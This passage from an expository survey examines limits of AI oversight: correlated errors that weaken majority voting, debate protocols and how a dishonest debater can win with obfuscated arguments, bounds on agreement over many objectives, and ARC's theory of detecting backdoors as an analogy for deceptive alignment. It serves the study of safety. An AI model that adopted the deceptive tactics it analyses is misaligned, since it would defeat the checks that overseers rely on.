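Meyerson and colleagues also counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. A uniform error rate would produce at most one or two such steps in the whole run. They found many more when the system tried to repair badly formatted answers, and fewer when it discarded them.

Voting has also failed to correct a model's consistent errors in other long tasks. *LEAD* (2026) reports that a single step on which a model is consistently wrong makes success statistically impossible, even with majority voting. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed MD5, a standard digital fingerprint, through 196 dependent steps. Voting made the arithmetic reliable but did not remove a skip from 40 to 48, a reproducible error specific to that model.

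### Shared mistakes in independently written programs

Software engineers studied common-cause error long before language models existed. One proposal for critical software was to have several teams write the same program separately, then take a vote among the programs' outputs. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with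 about 126 expected if they had failed independently.

Four of the programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Others had checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson saw no ambiguity in the specification that would explain the shared faults they examined, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

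Despite this correlation, a majority vote of all 27 programs would have been right on every test, because no more than eight failed on any one. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the independence assumption implies. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify the assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

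In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding agents with 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common shared mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

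Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for single programs to 131 for majorities of three. The worst groups of three failed on 419 tests, because a group fails whenever two of its members fail on the same test. A vote among all 48 programs would have been right on every test, since 27 of them never failed.

### Shared mistakes among language models

The programming experiments favored voting because only a minority of programs made each mistake. But when language models answer questions of knowledge or judgment, the most common answer is often wrong.

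*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, using data from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the models chose the same option in 60 percent of these cases, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

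Models from the same company agreed more often, but on Helm accuracy had a larger effect. The regression estimate of agreement on Helm is about 60 percent for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Some of this increase could be an artifact of the benchmark. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on an answer that is marked as an error.

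Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They compute the probability c_obs that two models give the same answer, and the probability c_exp that two independent models of the same accuracy would do so. Their similarity score is

(c_obs - c_exp) / (1 - c_exp),

which is 0 for models that agree no more than chance predicts and 1 for models that always agree. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate groups had higher similarity scores. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty explains little of the trend. Both studies cover models available by early 2025 and rely largely on multiple-choice questions, which limit the number of ways to be wrong.

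*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on a benchmark of Colombian law, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

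### Whether diversity lowers the floor

The natural reply is to make the voters differ more. Li and Hai (2026) provide the most direct evidence on this in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept a factual claim, a mathematical solution, a program, or an answer to a question that invites a common misconception.

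In their statistical model, each vote depends on a score with a shared random part and a private one, and ρ is the fraction of the variance that is shared. A large committee averages out the private part only. If each member is right with probability p > 1/2, the error of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(-Φ^(-1)(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The floor disappears as ρ approaches 0, and at ρ = 1 the committee is no better than one member. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same limit and shows that, in a symmetric version of the model, no better way of combining the votes exists.

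For repeated samples of the same model, Li and Hai found a median ρ of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three samples brought almost no improvement. For open-weight models from different families, the average ρ was about 0.6. According to the formula, a large committee of such models would reduce the error rate from 20 percent to about 14 percent, or from 1 percent to about 0.13 percent, which is still about 1,300 errors in a million steps. A committee whose members are right 99 percent of the time would need a ρ of about 0.17 to reach one error in 100 million, if the normal distribution is accurate at such small probabilities.

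Differences between the tasks probably explain why the near-perfect correlation between samples of one model seems to conflict with the million-step result. In the Hanoi puzzle, the model had the right procedure in its prompt and occasionally made a mistake, which a new sample usually avoided. But a model that believes a popular misconception will repeat it in most samples. The success of voting on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on the other.

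Taking votes from different model families seems to help, though it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the family itself. *Hidden Clones* (2026) argues that each family should get one vote when errors correlate more within families than between them, families differ in size, and each family is right more often than not. After adjusting for capability and task, however, Li and Hai could not establish that models from the same family shared more errors when judging bad items.

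Diversity can also reduce accuracy, because it may require weaker voters. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that only about 10 percent of three-model committees on one benchmark beat their best member. This comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, since an operator may not know in advance which member is best. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, the best three-judge panel was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

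Evidence for varying the prompt is weaker. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) had an open-weight OpenAI model attempt 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with up to eight votes on each. With the same prompt for every vote, the model solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. With three mixtures of four different prompts, it solved 40, 40 and 38. Runs with the standard prompt ranged from 34 to 42, so these results rule out a large benefit but not a small one. Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt to avoid misreadings tied to particular wording, but did not test this in the million-step run.

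Checking answers by a different method looks more promising than collecting more votes. Aksu shows that if a verifier accepts right answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by β/α. This assumes that the verifier's errors are independent of the model's, given whether the answer is right. Each extra vote in an answer's lead multiplies its odds by p/(1-p), which is less than 1 on any step where the model is usually wrong, but a verifier with different weaknesses can still help on those steps. At step 10,241 of the Hanoi run, a few lines of code checking whether moves were legal would have rejected both wrong candidates.

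Few questions of judgment can be tested so simply, so the verifier is often another language model. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a large Llama model 67 percent correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, with 51 percent correct to the small Qwen model's 41 percent.

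## The computation of a debate opponent

Debate training rewards the opponent for finding mistakes in the other debater's answer, whereas a model that grades another model's answer may have no incentive to look for them. Doubly-efficient debate requires one debater to write out every step of an argument that people could check, and for hard questions that argument may be far too long. Recursive debate avoids this. One debater splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent disputes one of them, the first debater splits that one further, and so on until a single small claim is left for a human to judge. The opponent has to identify which subclaim to dispute, which can take much more computation than making the argument did.

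### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that recursive debate can fail even when both debaters know that an argument is wrong. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrated it with RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit product of two secret primes. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. In their example, a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors because it has none below some number X and none above X.

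At least one of these subclaims is false, but the opponent cannot tell which. If it always could, it could factor the number by repeated halving. There are about 2^1024 candidates up to the square root, so an opponent who picks halves at random reaches the factor with probability roughly 2^-1024. The example still holds. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, the largest RSA number factored by September 2026 was RSA-260, less than half as long as the keys in ordinary use.

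Barnes and Christiano thought judges could learn to distrust arguments of this form, so they did not expect the trick to defeat debate. They were more worried by debates they had run between people on physics problems, where a dishonest debater could repeatedly choose a subclaim that sounded relevant and had about an even chance of being true if the overall answer was wrong. After enough rounds, the debater was either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to prove anything. Honest arguments looked much the same, and one had about 30 parts with less than half of it written out. Judges often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a final subclaim to side with the honest debater.

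They concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must either be small or be robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the opponent an easier task. One system, the prover, makes the argument. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, without locating a flaw.

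1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no with that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims, whose truth values determine the claim's truth value by a fixed rule.
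3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims. The protocol draws a truth value for each and applies the rule. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and steps 2 and 3 start again with that subclaim.
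5. After d levels of splitting, a human judges the remaining claim. The prover again bets on the direction of the estimator's error, this time measured against the human judgment.

The estimator's payoff is the negative of the prover's. In the factoring example, the estimator can run a fast test and report that the number is almost certainly not prime. When the prover splits the range of possible factors into q intervals, the estimator gives each claim that an interval contains no factor a 1/q chance of being false. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it cannot pick an interval for which this estimate is badly wrong, and its bets earn almost nothing.

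### Stability

An estimator could try to cheat an honest prover in a similar way, by spreading a large error over many subclaims so that each probability is only slightly off. The protocol can prevent this only if small errors in the subclaims cannot add up to a large error in the claim. In the corrected version of the theory, a decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every t, the resulting probability for the claim is within ρt of the truth whenever each subclaim's probability is within t of the truth, however the errors are correlated.

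Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on a topic support it, and two thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, an estimator must misreport at least a quarter of the supporting papers. If each paper's probability is off by at most t, the expected share of supporting papers misreported is at most t, so the chance that this share reaches a quarter is at most 4t. This decomposition has ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper can reverse the majority, and ρ is 50. A claim that requires all q subclaims to be true has ρ = q.

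The stakes increase by a factor of ρ at each level. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the initial reward is at most 1/256, and the stakes are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 for the bets at the three levels and 1 for the bet on the human judgment. Suppose the prover is honest but the estimator insists that the prover's correct answer is certainly wrong. The estimator avoids losing the initial 1/256. To stay consistent, it must then be wrong by at least 1/4 on some subclaim at the next level, then by 1/16, then by 1/64, and it loses 1/64 on the final bet. If it becomes truthful earlier, it loses at least as much for the inconsistency, so it always loses more by lying than it gains.

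### The corrected theorem

A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem of the 2025 preprint by changing the definition of stability and the rewards. The preprint measured errors in each subclaim's probability given the answers already drawn, and it assumed that errors shrink by at least half from the subclaims to the claim. The revision measures errors in each subclaim's overall probability and lets them grow by a factor of ρ. Errors cannot be assumed to shrink on this measure, because an estimator that has probability t of reversing a decisive group of subclaims all at once is off by t on each subclaim and on the claim.

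The corrected result has two parts. In the second part, n is the length of the question in bits, and a circuit is a network of elementary operations called gates. Each gate may also run the prover.

- Completeness: suppose the honest argument is ρ-stable on all but a fraction ε of questions, and the prover can answer every subclaim in it on all but a fraction ε. An honest prover then has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on all but a fraction 2ε of questions, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power.
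- Soundness: for every prover and every η > 0, some estimator with a circuit of size on the order of q · 2^(3q) · n · d^2 / η^2 keeps the prover's average payoff below P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly.

η limits what a prover can gain on average beyond the reward for correct answers. It has to be small compared with 1/ρ^(d+1), the most an honest prover can count on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set η = ε/ρ^(d+1) and have the prover commit to a strategy before the estimator responds as well as it can. If both come within ε/ρ^(d+1) of their best possible payoffs, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 - 5ε. The exceptional questions in the completeness condition contribute 2ε of the 5ε, the unearned gain η contributes ε, and imperfect play by the two debaters contributes 2ε.

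The next table uses ρ = 4 and d = 3, so that ρ^(d+1) = 256. The last column assumes seven subclaims per level and a question of 1,000 bits, and it omits the constant factor that the theorem leaves unspecified. (A majority of four out of seven has ρ = 4.)

| Bound on wrong answers (5ε) | 1/η^2 | Gates, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (ε = 0.01) | 6.6 × 10^8 | 9 × 10^19 |
| 10^-3 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^23 |
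| 10^-6 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 10^-9 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^35 |

Halving the error takes four times as much computation, and reducing it a thousandfold takes a million times as much. The error is therefore inverse-polynomial in the estimator's computation. To make it negligible in a parameter λ, the trainers would need a circuit larger than any polynomial in λ, at least according to this bound.

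Even the computation in the first row is beyond any realistic budget if many of the gates run a large model. The factor 2^(3q) also limits the protocol to a few subclaims at a time. With 99 papers, the factor would be about 10^89.

The trainers choose the estimator's size, but they have to take the prover into account. Since the estimator may run the prover at every gate, it can need many times as much computation as the prover, and this amount grows in proportion to the prover's own computation. With a good cipher, by contrast, a longer key mainly adds work for the attacker.

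### Why the cost grows with the square

The soundness proof constructs an estimator that assigns probabilities to answers, such that the prover cannot tell answers drawn from these probabilities from the true answers. For any test the prover could run with a limited amount of extra computation, the average scores on the two sets of answers differ by less than δ. The unearned gain over the whole debate is at most (2d + 1)δ, so the proof sets δ = η/(2d + 1) to keep the gain to at most η.

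The construction starts with equal probabilities for all 2^q combinations of answers. As long as some test can detect a difference of δ or more, it shifts the probabilities in the direction that test indicates. This is online gradient descent, a standard optimization method, and its convergence theorem implies that after T corrections the average detected difference is at most 3 · √(2^q / T). Each correction is made only when the difference is at least δ, so there are at most 9 · 2^q / δ^2 corrections. Each one adds a layer to the estimator's circuit, which is why the circuit's size depends on 1/η^2.

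A small difference between the estimator and the truth takes more computation to remove because each correction achieves less. Unlike repeated checks with fresh randomness, the corrections do not reduce the error by a constant factor each time.

Cryptographers face a similar computational burden when they replace secret information with a simulation that no small circuit can distinguish from it. *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) reduced the dependence of the simulator's size on the detectable difference ε from 1/ε^4 to 1/ε^2. For ε = 2^-60, this factor falls from 2^240 to 2^120. Unlike the estimator, which someone has to build and run, this simulator only has to exist inside a security proof.

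The proof shows that a suitable circuit exists but not how to build it, because each correction compares the estimator with the true answers, which nobody can compute in reasonable time. Training would have to find the circuit by other means. The bound is only an upper limit on the size required, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the open question of whether a much smaller estimator could do the same job.

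### Repeating the debate

Running the same debate many times would not compensate for a small estimator. The theorem bounds how often the trained prover is wrong over a distribution of questions, but not on any particular question. If the prover consistently gives the wrong answer on a fraction 5ε of questions, repeating the debate on those questions produces the same wrong answers. The payoff in a single debate also doesn't establish whether the answer is correct, because it is only imperfectly correlated with correctness.

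This matters most for rare, irreversible decisions. If one question in a million leads to such a decision, a prover could answer it wrongly every time and still satisfy the theorem for any 5ε above 10^-6. To rule that out, the trainers would need the table's 1/η^2 value of 1.6 × 10^18 and a training distribution that gives the rare question the same weight as it has in use.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a different protocol, which does allow useful repetition and handles the same class of stable problems without an estimator. The prover splits the claim into subclaims and states which are true. The opponent calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in those answers, using fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory that is equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise,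 the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the end, a human judges a single claim.

In the example with the papers, a prover who falsely reports that two thirds of them support a claim must be lying about at least a quarter of those. A random choice among them lands on a false one with probability at least 1/4. With a limit of ρ and d levels, a wrong answer loses the debate with probability at least ρ^(-d), even though the opponent never has to know which subclaims are false. The bound holds for every question and every strategy of the prover, and the probability ranges over the opponent's own random choices. N runs therefore all miss a wrong answer with probability at most

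(1 - ρ^(-d))^N,

even if the prover adapts to earlier runs.

For ρ = 4 and d = 3, each run catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/64. It takes 191 runs to bring the error below 5 percent and 1,316 to bring it below 10^-9. Another 439 runs reduce it a further thousandfold. Stable problems therefore do not in themselves require the quadratic growth in computation, which comes from prover-estimator debate and its proof. In the newer protocol, the number of runs works much like the parameter σ in the overseer's spot checks.

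Deeper arguments still require much more computation to check. Li and colleagues prove that, in the worst case for a given ρ, a checker that can only query human judgment needs at least (1 - 2ε) · ρ^d queries to be right with probability 1 - ε. The proof assumes that the human questions at the bottom of the argument are all different, and it counts queries by the judge and an honest opponent together. At ρ = 4, going from three levels to ten raises ρ^d from 64 to about a million, and the number of runs needed for an error of 10^-9 from 1,316 to about 22 million.

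The theorem also assumes that human judgment never varies. An honest prover then wins every run, so the overseer can reject an answer after a single loss. But if judges make independent slips one time in a thousand, an honest prover wins all 1,316 runs only about 27 percent of the time. The overseer could allow a few losses, because a dishonest prover would lose at least about 20. This no longer works at ten levels, where the guaranteed chance of catching a lie is only about one in a million per run, far below the rate of human slips. Having several judges vote on each final claim would help, but only with independent slips.

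### Honest arguments that depend on every step

Both protocols prevent a dishonest prover from winning with an obfuscated argument, but they may also prevent an honest prover from winning with a good one. A mathematical proof is usually valid only if every step is. If the proof splits into q parts at each level, ρ equals q, and ρ^d is the number of steps in the whole proof. The newer protocol then takes about as much work as checking every step, and if the agreed limit on ρ is lower than q, the honest prover loses at once.

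In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes objected that the 2025 protocol does not solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. Barnes argued that the problem had always been to distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The theorem is consistent with this objection, because only completeness requires stability. The theorem's practical value therefore depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

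To make more arguments stable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and leaving only the less exact ones to debate. They also showed in 2025 that a claim with enough independent pieces of evidence has a stable argument, based on a majority vote over that evidence. But the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. If several pieces share a mistake, the vote can confirm a false claim, so independence, which was needed only for usefulness, becomes necessary for safety.

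In the same discussion, Irving gave another condition, that the estimator must have the prover's knowledge. In the theory, the estimator gets this knowledge by running the prover. If the estimator cannot consult the prover, and the prover is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects the prover to find arguments that the estimator cannot defend against. A safety case built on this kind of debate would have to show that the two systems remain closely matched.

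*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train language models on the protocol, in which the estimator did not learn to give reliable probabilities. The experiments used Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions, with larger models in place of the human judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and its prover hardly changed during training. The larger trained models did not learn reliably either. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near one half.

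Guan and Hou do not regard this as a refutation of the theory, and it would be a weak one because their debates were shallow, their models were far below the current state of the art, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment does show that ordinary training can fail to find an equilibrium in which honesty is rewarded, even when one exists. Because the estimators barely improved, the results cannot show how quickly error falls with more computation.

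## The size of the task and of the model in formal definitions

In prover-estimator debate, the trainers can lower the error by using a larger estimator. Other formal definitions related to safe AI also contain a quantity that can grow without limit, such as the number of values people want an AI system to respect or the size of the model. In the two examples with the most developed theory, the guarantee becomes harder to obtain as this quantity grows.

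### Agreement on many objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a communication problem among N agents, some human and some AI, who have to agree on M objectives. Each objective is a function f_j that gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. A task has up to D states. Each agent starts with its own probabilities for these states (its prior) and some private information about which state is the actual one. The agents then exchange messages about the scores they expect, and use them to rule out states. They ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agree if, for every objective j and every pair of agents i and k,

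Pr(|E_i[f_j] - E_k[f_j]| ≤ ε) > 1 - δ,

where E_i[f_j] is the score that agent i expects after the last message. Here ε is the largest disagreement the definition tolerates, and the probability ranges over the states of the task. The full definition allows different values of ε and δ for each objective.

Suppose an AI assistant is about to email a file. The score is 0 if the file contains customer data and the recipient is an outsider, and 1 otherwise. The human knows who the recipient is and believes that half of all files contain customer data. The assistant knows what is in the file and believes that one recipient in ten is an outsider. When the score is 0, the human initially expects 0.5 and the assistant expects 0.9. The human announces 0.5. The human would have announced 1 if the recipient were a colleague, so the assistant concludes that the recipient is an outsider and lowers its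 expectation to 0. When the assistant announces 0, the human learns that the file contains customer data, so after two messages both expect exactly 0.

This task has four states, but each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number, and thirty facts give about a billion. Nayebi proves that rational agents with unlimited computing power reach agreement, with total failure probability δ, after a number of messages on the order of

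M · N^2 · D + M^3 · N^7 / (ε^2 · δ^2).

The first term covers the messages needed to reach a common prior. In the proof, agents who still disagree always rule out some state within about N messages, which can happen at most about N · D times per objective. The second term covers the messages needed to reach agreement from there. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an early version of the paper, contrasts this with Scott Aaronson's result that two agents who share a prior from the start need only about 1/(δ · ε^2) messages, however many states there are.

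The first step does not seem to cover agents without private information. If two agents know nothing about the state, one may expect a score of 0.2 and the other 0.8. Announcing these numbers rules out no state, so the agents can repeat them forever without agreeing. The bound is best read as applying to disagreements that private information can settle.

Nayebi also shows that in some cases any protocol requires at least on the order of M · N^2 · log(1/ε) bits of communication. The table gives both bounds without their constant factors, for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The five objectives could be Nayebi's examples: helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy.

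| M | N | D | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound, first term (messages) | Upper bound, second term (messages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2^10 | 66 | 2.0 × 10^4 | 6.4 × 10^8 |
| 10 | 2 | 2^10 | 133 | 4.1 × 10^4 | 5.1 × 10^9 |
| 5 | 4 | 2^10 | 266 | 8.2 × 10^4 | 8.2 × 10^10 |
| 5 | 2 | 2^30 | 66 | 2.1 × 10^10 | 6.4 × 10^8 |
| 5 | 2 | 2^60 | 66 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 6.4 × 10^8 |

The gap between the bounds is very large, and the general lower bound does not depend on D. A stronger lower bound does depend on D and is on the order of M · N^2 · (D · ν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the priors are. It applies only to protocols in which each bit shifts the odds between states by at most a constant factor and the agents first construct a common prior in a particular way. With ν = 0.1, it gives about two billion bits for the fourth row. So there is good evidence that protocols in this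 class need many bits when the state space is large, but less evidence that protocols in general do.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. But the lower bound grows only in proportion to M, the number of separate objectives, so this conclusion requires M to be exponentially large.

Real agents also have limited computing power. For two such agents with a common prior, one objective and the very lenient values ε = δ = 1/2, Nayebi's upper bound on the time to reach agreement is a number with about 19 trillion digits. Agreement could take far less time than this. Nayebi also constructs a case in which agents who estimate one another's beliefs by sampling need on the order of e^D samples, whatever protocol they use. For D = 50 states, that is about 5 × 10^21 samples. The number of samples is exponential in this case because Nayebi chose priors that differ by only about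 e^(-D).

M, N and D have the opposite effect to λ. Raising any of them increases the work needed for the same ε and δ, so nobody would do it to gain safety. Nayebi therefore recommends keeping the list of shared objectives short and concentrating oversight on the most dangerous parts of the state space. Designers would want to reduce δ, but reducing it a thousandfold multiplies the second term by a million, as with the estimator's computation in debate.

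The definition also has no attacker, and the agents can agree and still be wrong. If the assistant in the example had believed that half of all recipients were outsiders, both parties would have expected 0.5 in the bad state before exchanging any messages. They would have agreed exactly, although the true score was 0.

### How rare a hidden trigger must be

A backdoor is a hidden modification that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines the conditions under which a defender can detect a backdoor at the moment a trigger activates it. The definition is a game about a class of functions that map each n-bit input to 0 or 1.

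1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. The game draws a trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which. The defender has a full description of the function and can sample further inputs.

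A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 - δ if some detection method wins with at least that probability against every attacker. The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger, because otherwise the defender might do no better than random guessing, even for a very simple class.

The answer depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible assignment of 0s and 1s. For example, the class of rules that flag an input whenever its score exceeds some threshold has VC dimension 1. A single input can be flagged or passed, depending on the threshold, but if two inputs have different scores, no threshold flags the lower one and passes the higher one. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters,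 according to the Alignment Research Center's companion post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible defender fails with probability proportional to VC · ε, up to constant factors, capped at the one half achieved by guessing. Confidence therefore tends to 1 if and only if ε = o(1/VC), meaning that VC · ε tends to 0. A backdoor that changes fewer inputs is easier to detect.

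This is because the defender can learn a clean copy of the function. The defender trains a new function on about 1/(5ε) examples labeled by the suspect one, and checks whether the two agree on the input in question. This can fail if the examples include an input that the attacker changed, which happens with probability at most about 1/5, or if there are too few examples to predict the original answer, which happens with probability at most about 5 · VC · ε. Repeating the procedure with fresh examples and taking a majority vote exponentially reduces the effect of the first problem, but does not remove the second, because the answer on the same input may be hard for every copy to predict. The proof bounds the total failure probability by 15 · VC · ε, plus a term that vanishes as the number of votes grows.

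For a VC dimension of a billion and ε = 10^-12, this bound is 1.5 percent. Lowering it to 10^-12 would require limiting the attacker to ε below 7 × 10^-23. ε is a restriction on the attacker, and the defender does not choose it. Christiano and colleagues call n the security parameter, but increasing n helps only if ε shrinks faster than the VC dimension grows, because a larger VC dimension makes the model harder to defend at a fixed ε.

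ARC is interested in backdoors because it sees them as analogous to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training in order to misbehave later. Here f is a cooperative model and f* is a deceptive one. ARC argues that ε would be small compared with 1/VC, because otherwise the two models would often disagree during training, and training would remove the deception. This assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

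The argument makes it plausible that ε is at most around 1/VC, but the theorem requires it to be much smaller. If a model has 20 training examples per parameter and misbehaves on one input in 20 · VC, there is more than a one-in-three chance that training includes no such input. The bound is then 15/20, which is worse than guessing. A bound of 1 percent would require 1,500 examples per parameter. The constant 15 is an artifact of the proof, and ARC notes that VC bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, so a real detector might do much better.

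ARC considers the random choice of trigger a more basic problem. A deceptive model would misbehave when its reasoning indicated that it was no longer in training, not on a randomly chosen trigger. Training a clean copy might also reproduce the deception, since ordinary training produced it.

### Defenders with limited computation

The defender in the theorem may need exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, whenever ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ), a detector with confidence 1 - δ runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. If δ were negligible, 1/δ would grow faster than any polynomial in n, and the detector's running time could too. The definition therefore guarantees detection in time polynomial in n only for inverse-polynomial error.

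They took this form from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC learner sees random examples of an unknown function and, with probability at least 1 - δ, outputs a function whose error rate is at most ε. It counts as efficient if its running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learner to make the clean copies.

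The result is very different for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which ARC describes as essentially as expressive as neural networks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time detector does more than negligibly better than random guessing in the worst case, even if f and f* differ on only one of the 2^n inputs. The obstacle is purely computational, since a defender with unlimited computation would fail with only negligible probability in that case, because the VC dimension is polynomial in n and ε is 2^-n. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes the same gap in learning, where a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn these circuits but the known general method takes exponential time.

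This is a worst-case result, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of function used in the proof. They find it more plausible that a trained network is hard to understand in a looser sense. A defender of a real model may also have information that the defender in the game lacks, such as the training data and a record of the training process. ARC suggests that this extra information could make detection feasible even in the worst case.

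For decision trees, a simpler class, a detector can work without learning anything. A decision tree tests one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer 0 or 1. If all inputs are equally likely, the detector only has to reject inputs whose leaf is too deep. Two trees that disagree on the trigger also disagree on every other input that reaches the same pair of leaves. If the leaves are at depths a and b, these inputs make up at least a fraction 2^-(a+b) of all inputs, so if ε is small, at least one of the leaves must be deep.

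Random inputs rarely reach deep leaves. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most a 1,000 · 2^-30 chance, about one in a million, of reaching a leaf at depth 30 or more. If ε is at most 2^-60, a detector with a cutoff at depth 30 therefore raises a false alarm, or misses a backdoor, at most about once in a million games. Christiano and colleagues call such defenses mechanistic because they examine how the function computed its answer. They consider these defenses more promising for deceptive alignment than relearning the function, but have few examples.

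Whether efficient defense is strictly easier than learning is still partly open. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proved that it is when functions can consult a random oracle, a shared source of random answers. Their Conjecture 5.4 states that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), then some class of efficiently computable functions that use no oracle is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. The 2025 conference version of the paper, *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, still lists this as a conjecture, and nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation since. The paper also leaves open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable.

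### Cryptographic security games for AI systems

Recent proposals apply the format of cryptographic definitions to AI systems more directly. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, explains that an attacker in a cryptographic game is typically allowed to win with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible term. In one such game, the attacker has to tell which of two messages was encrypted.

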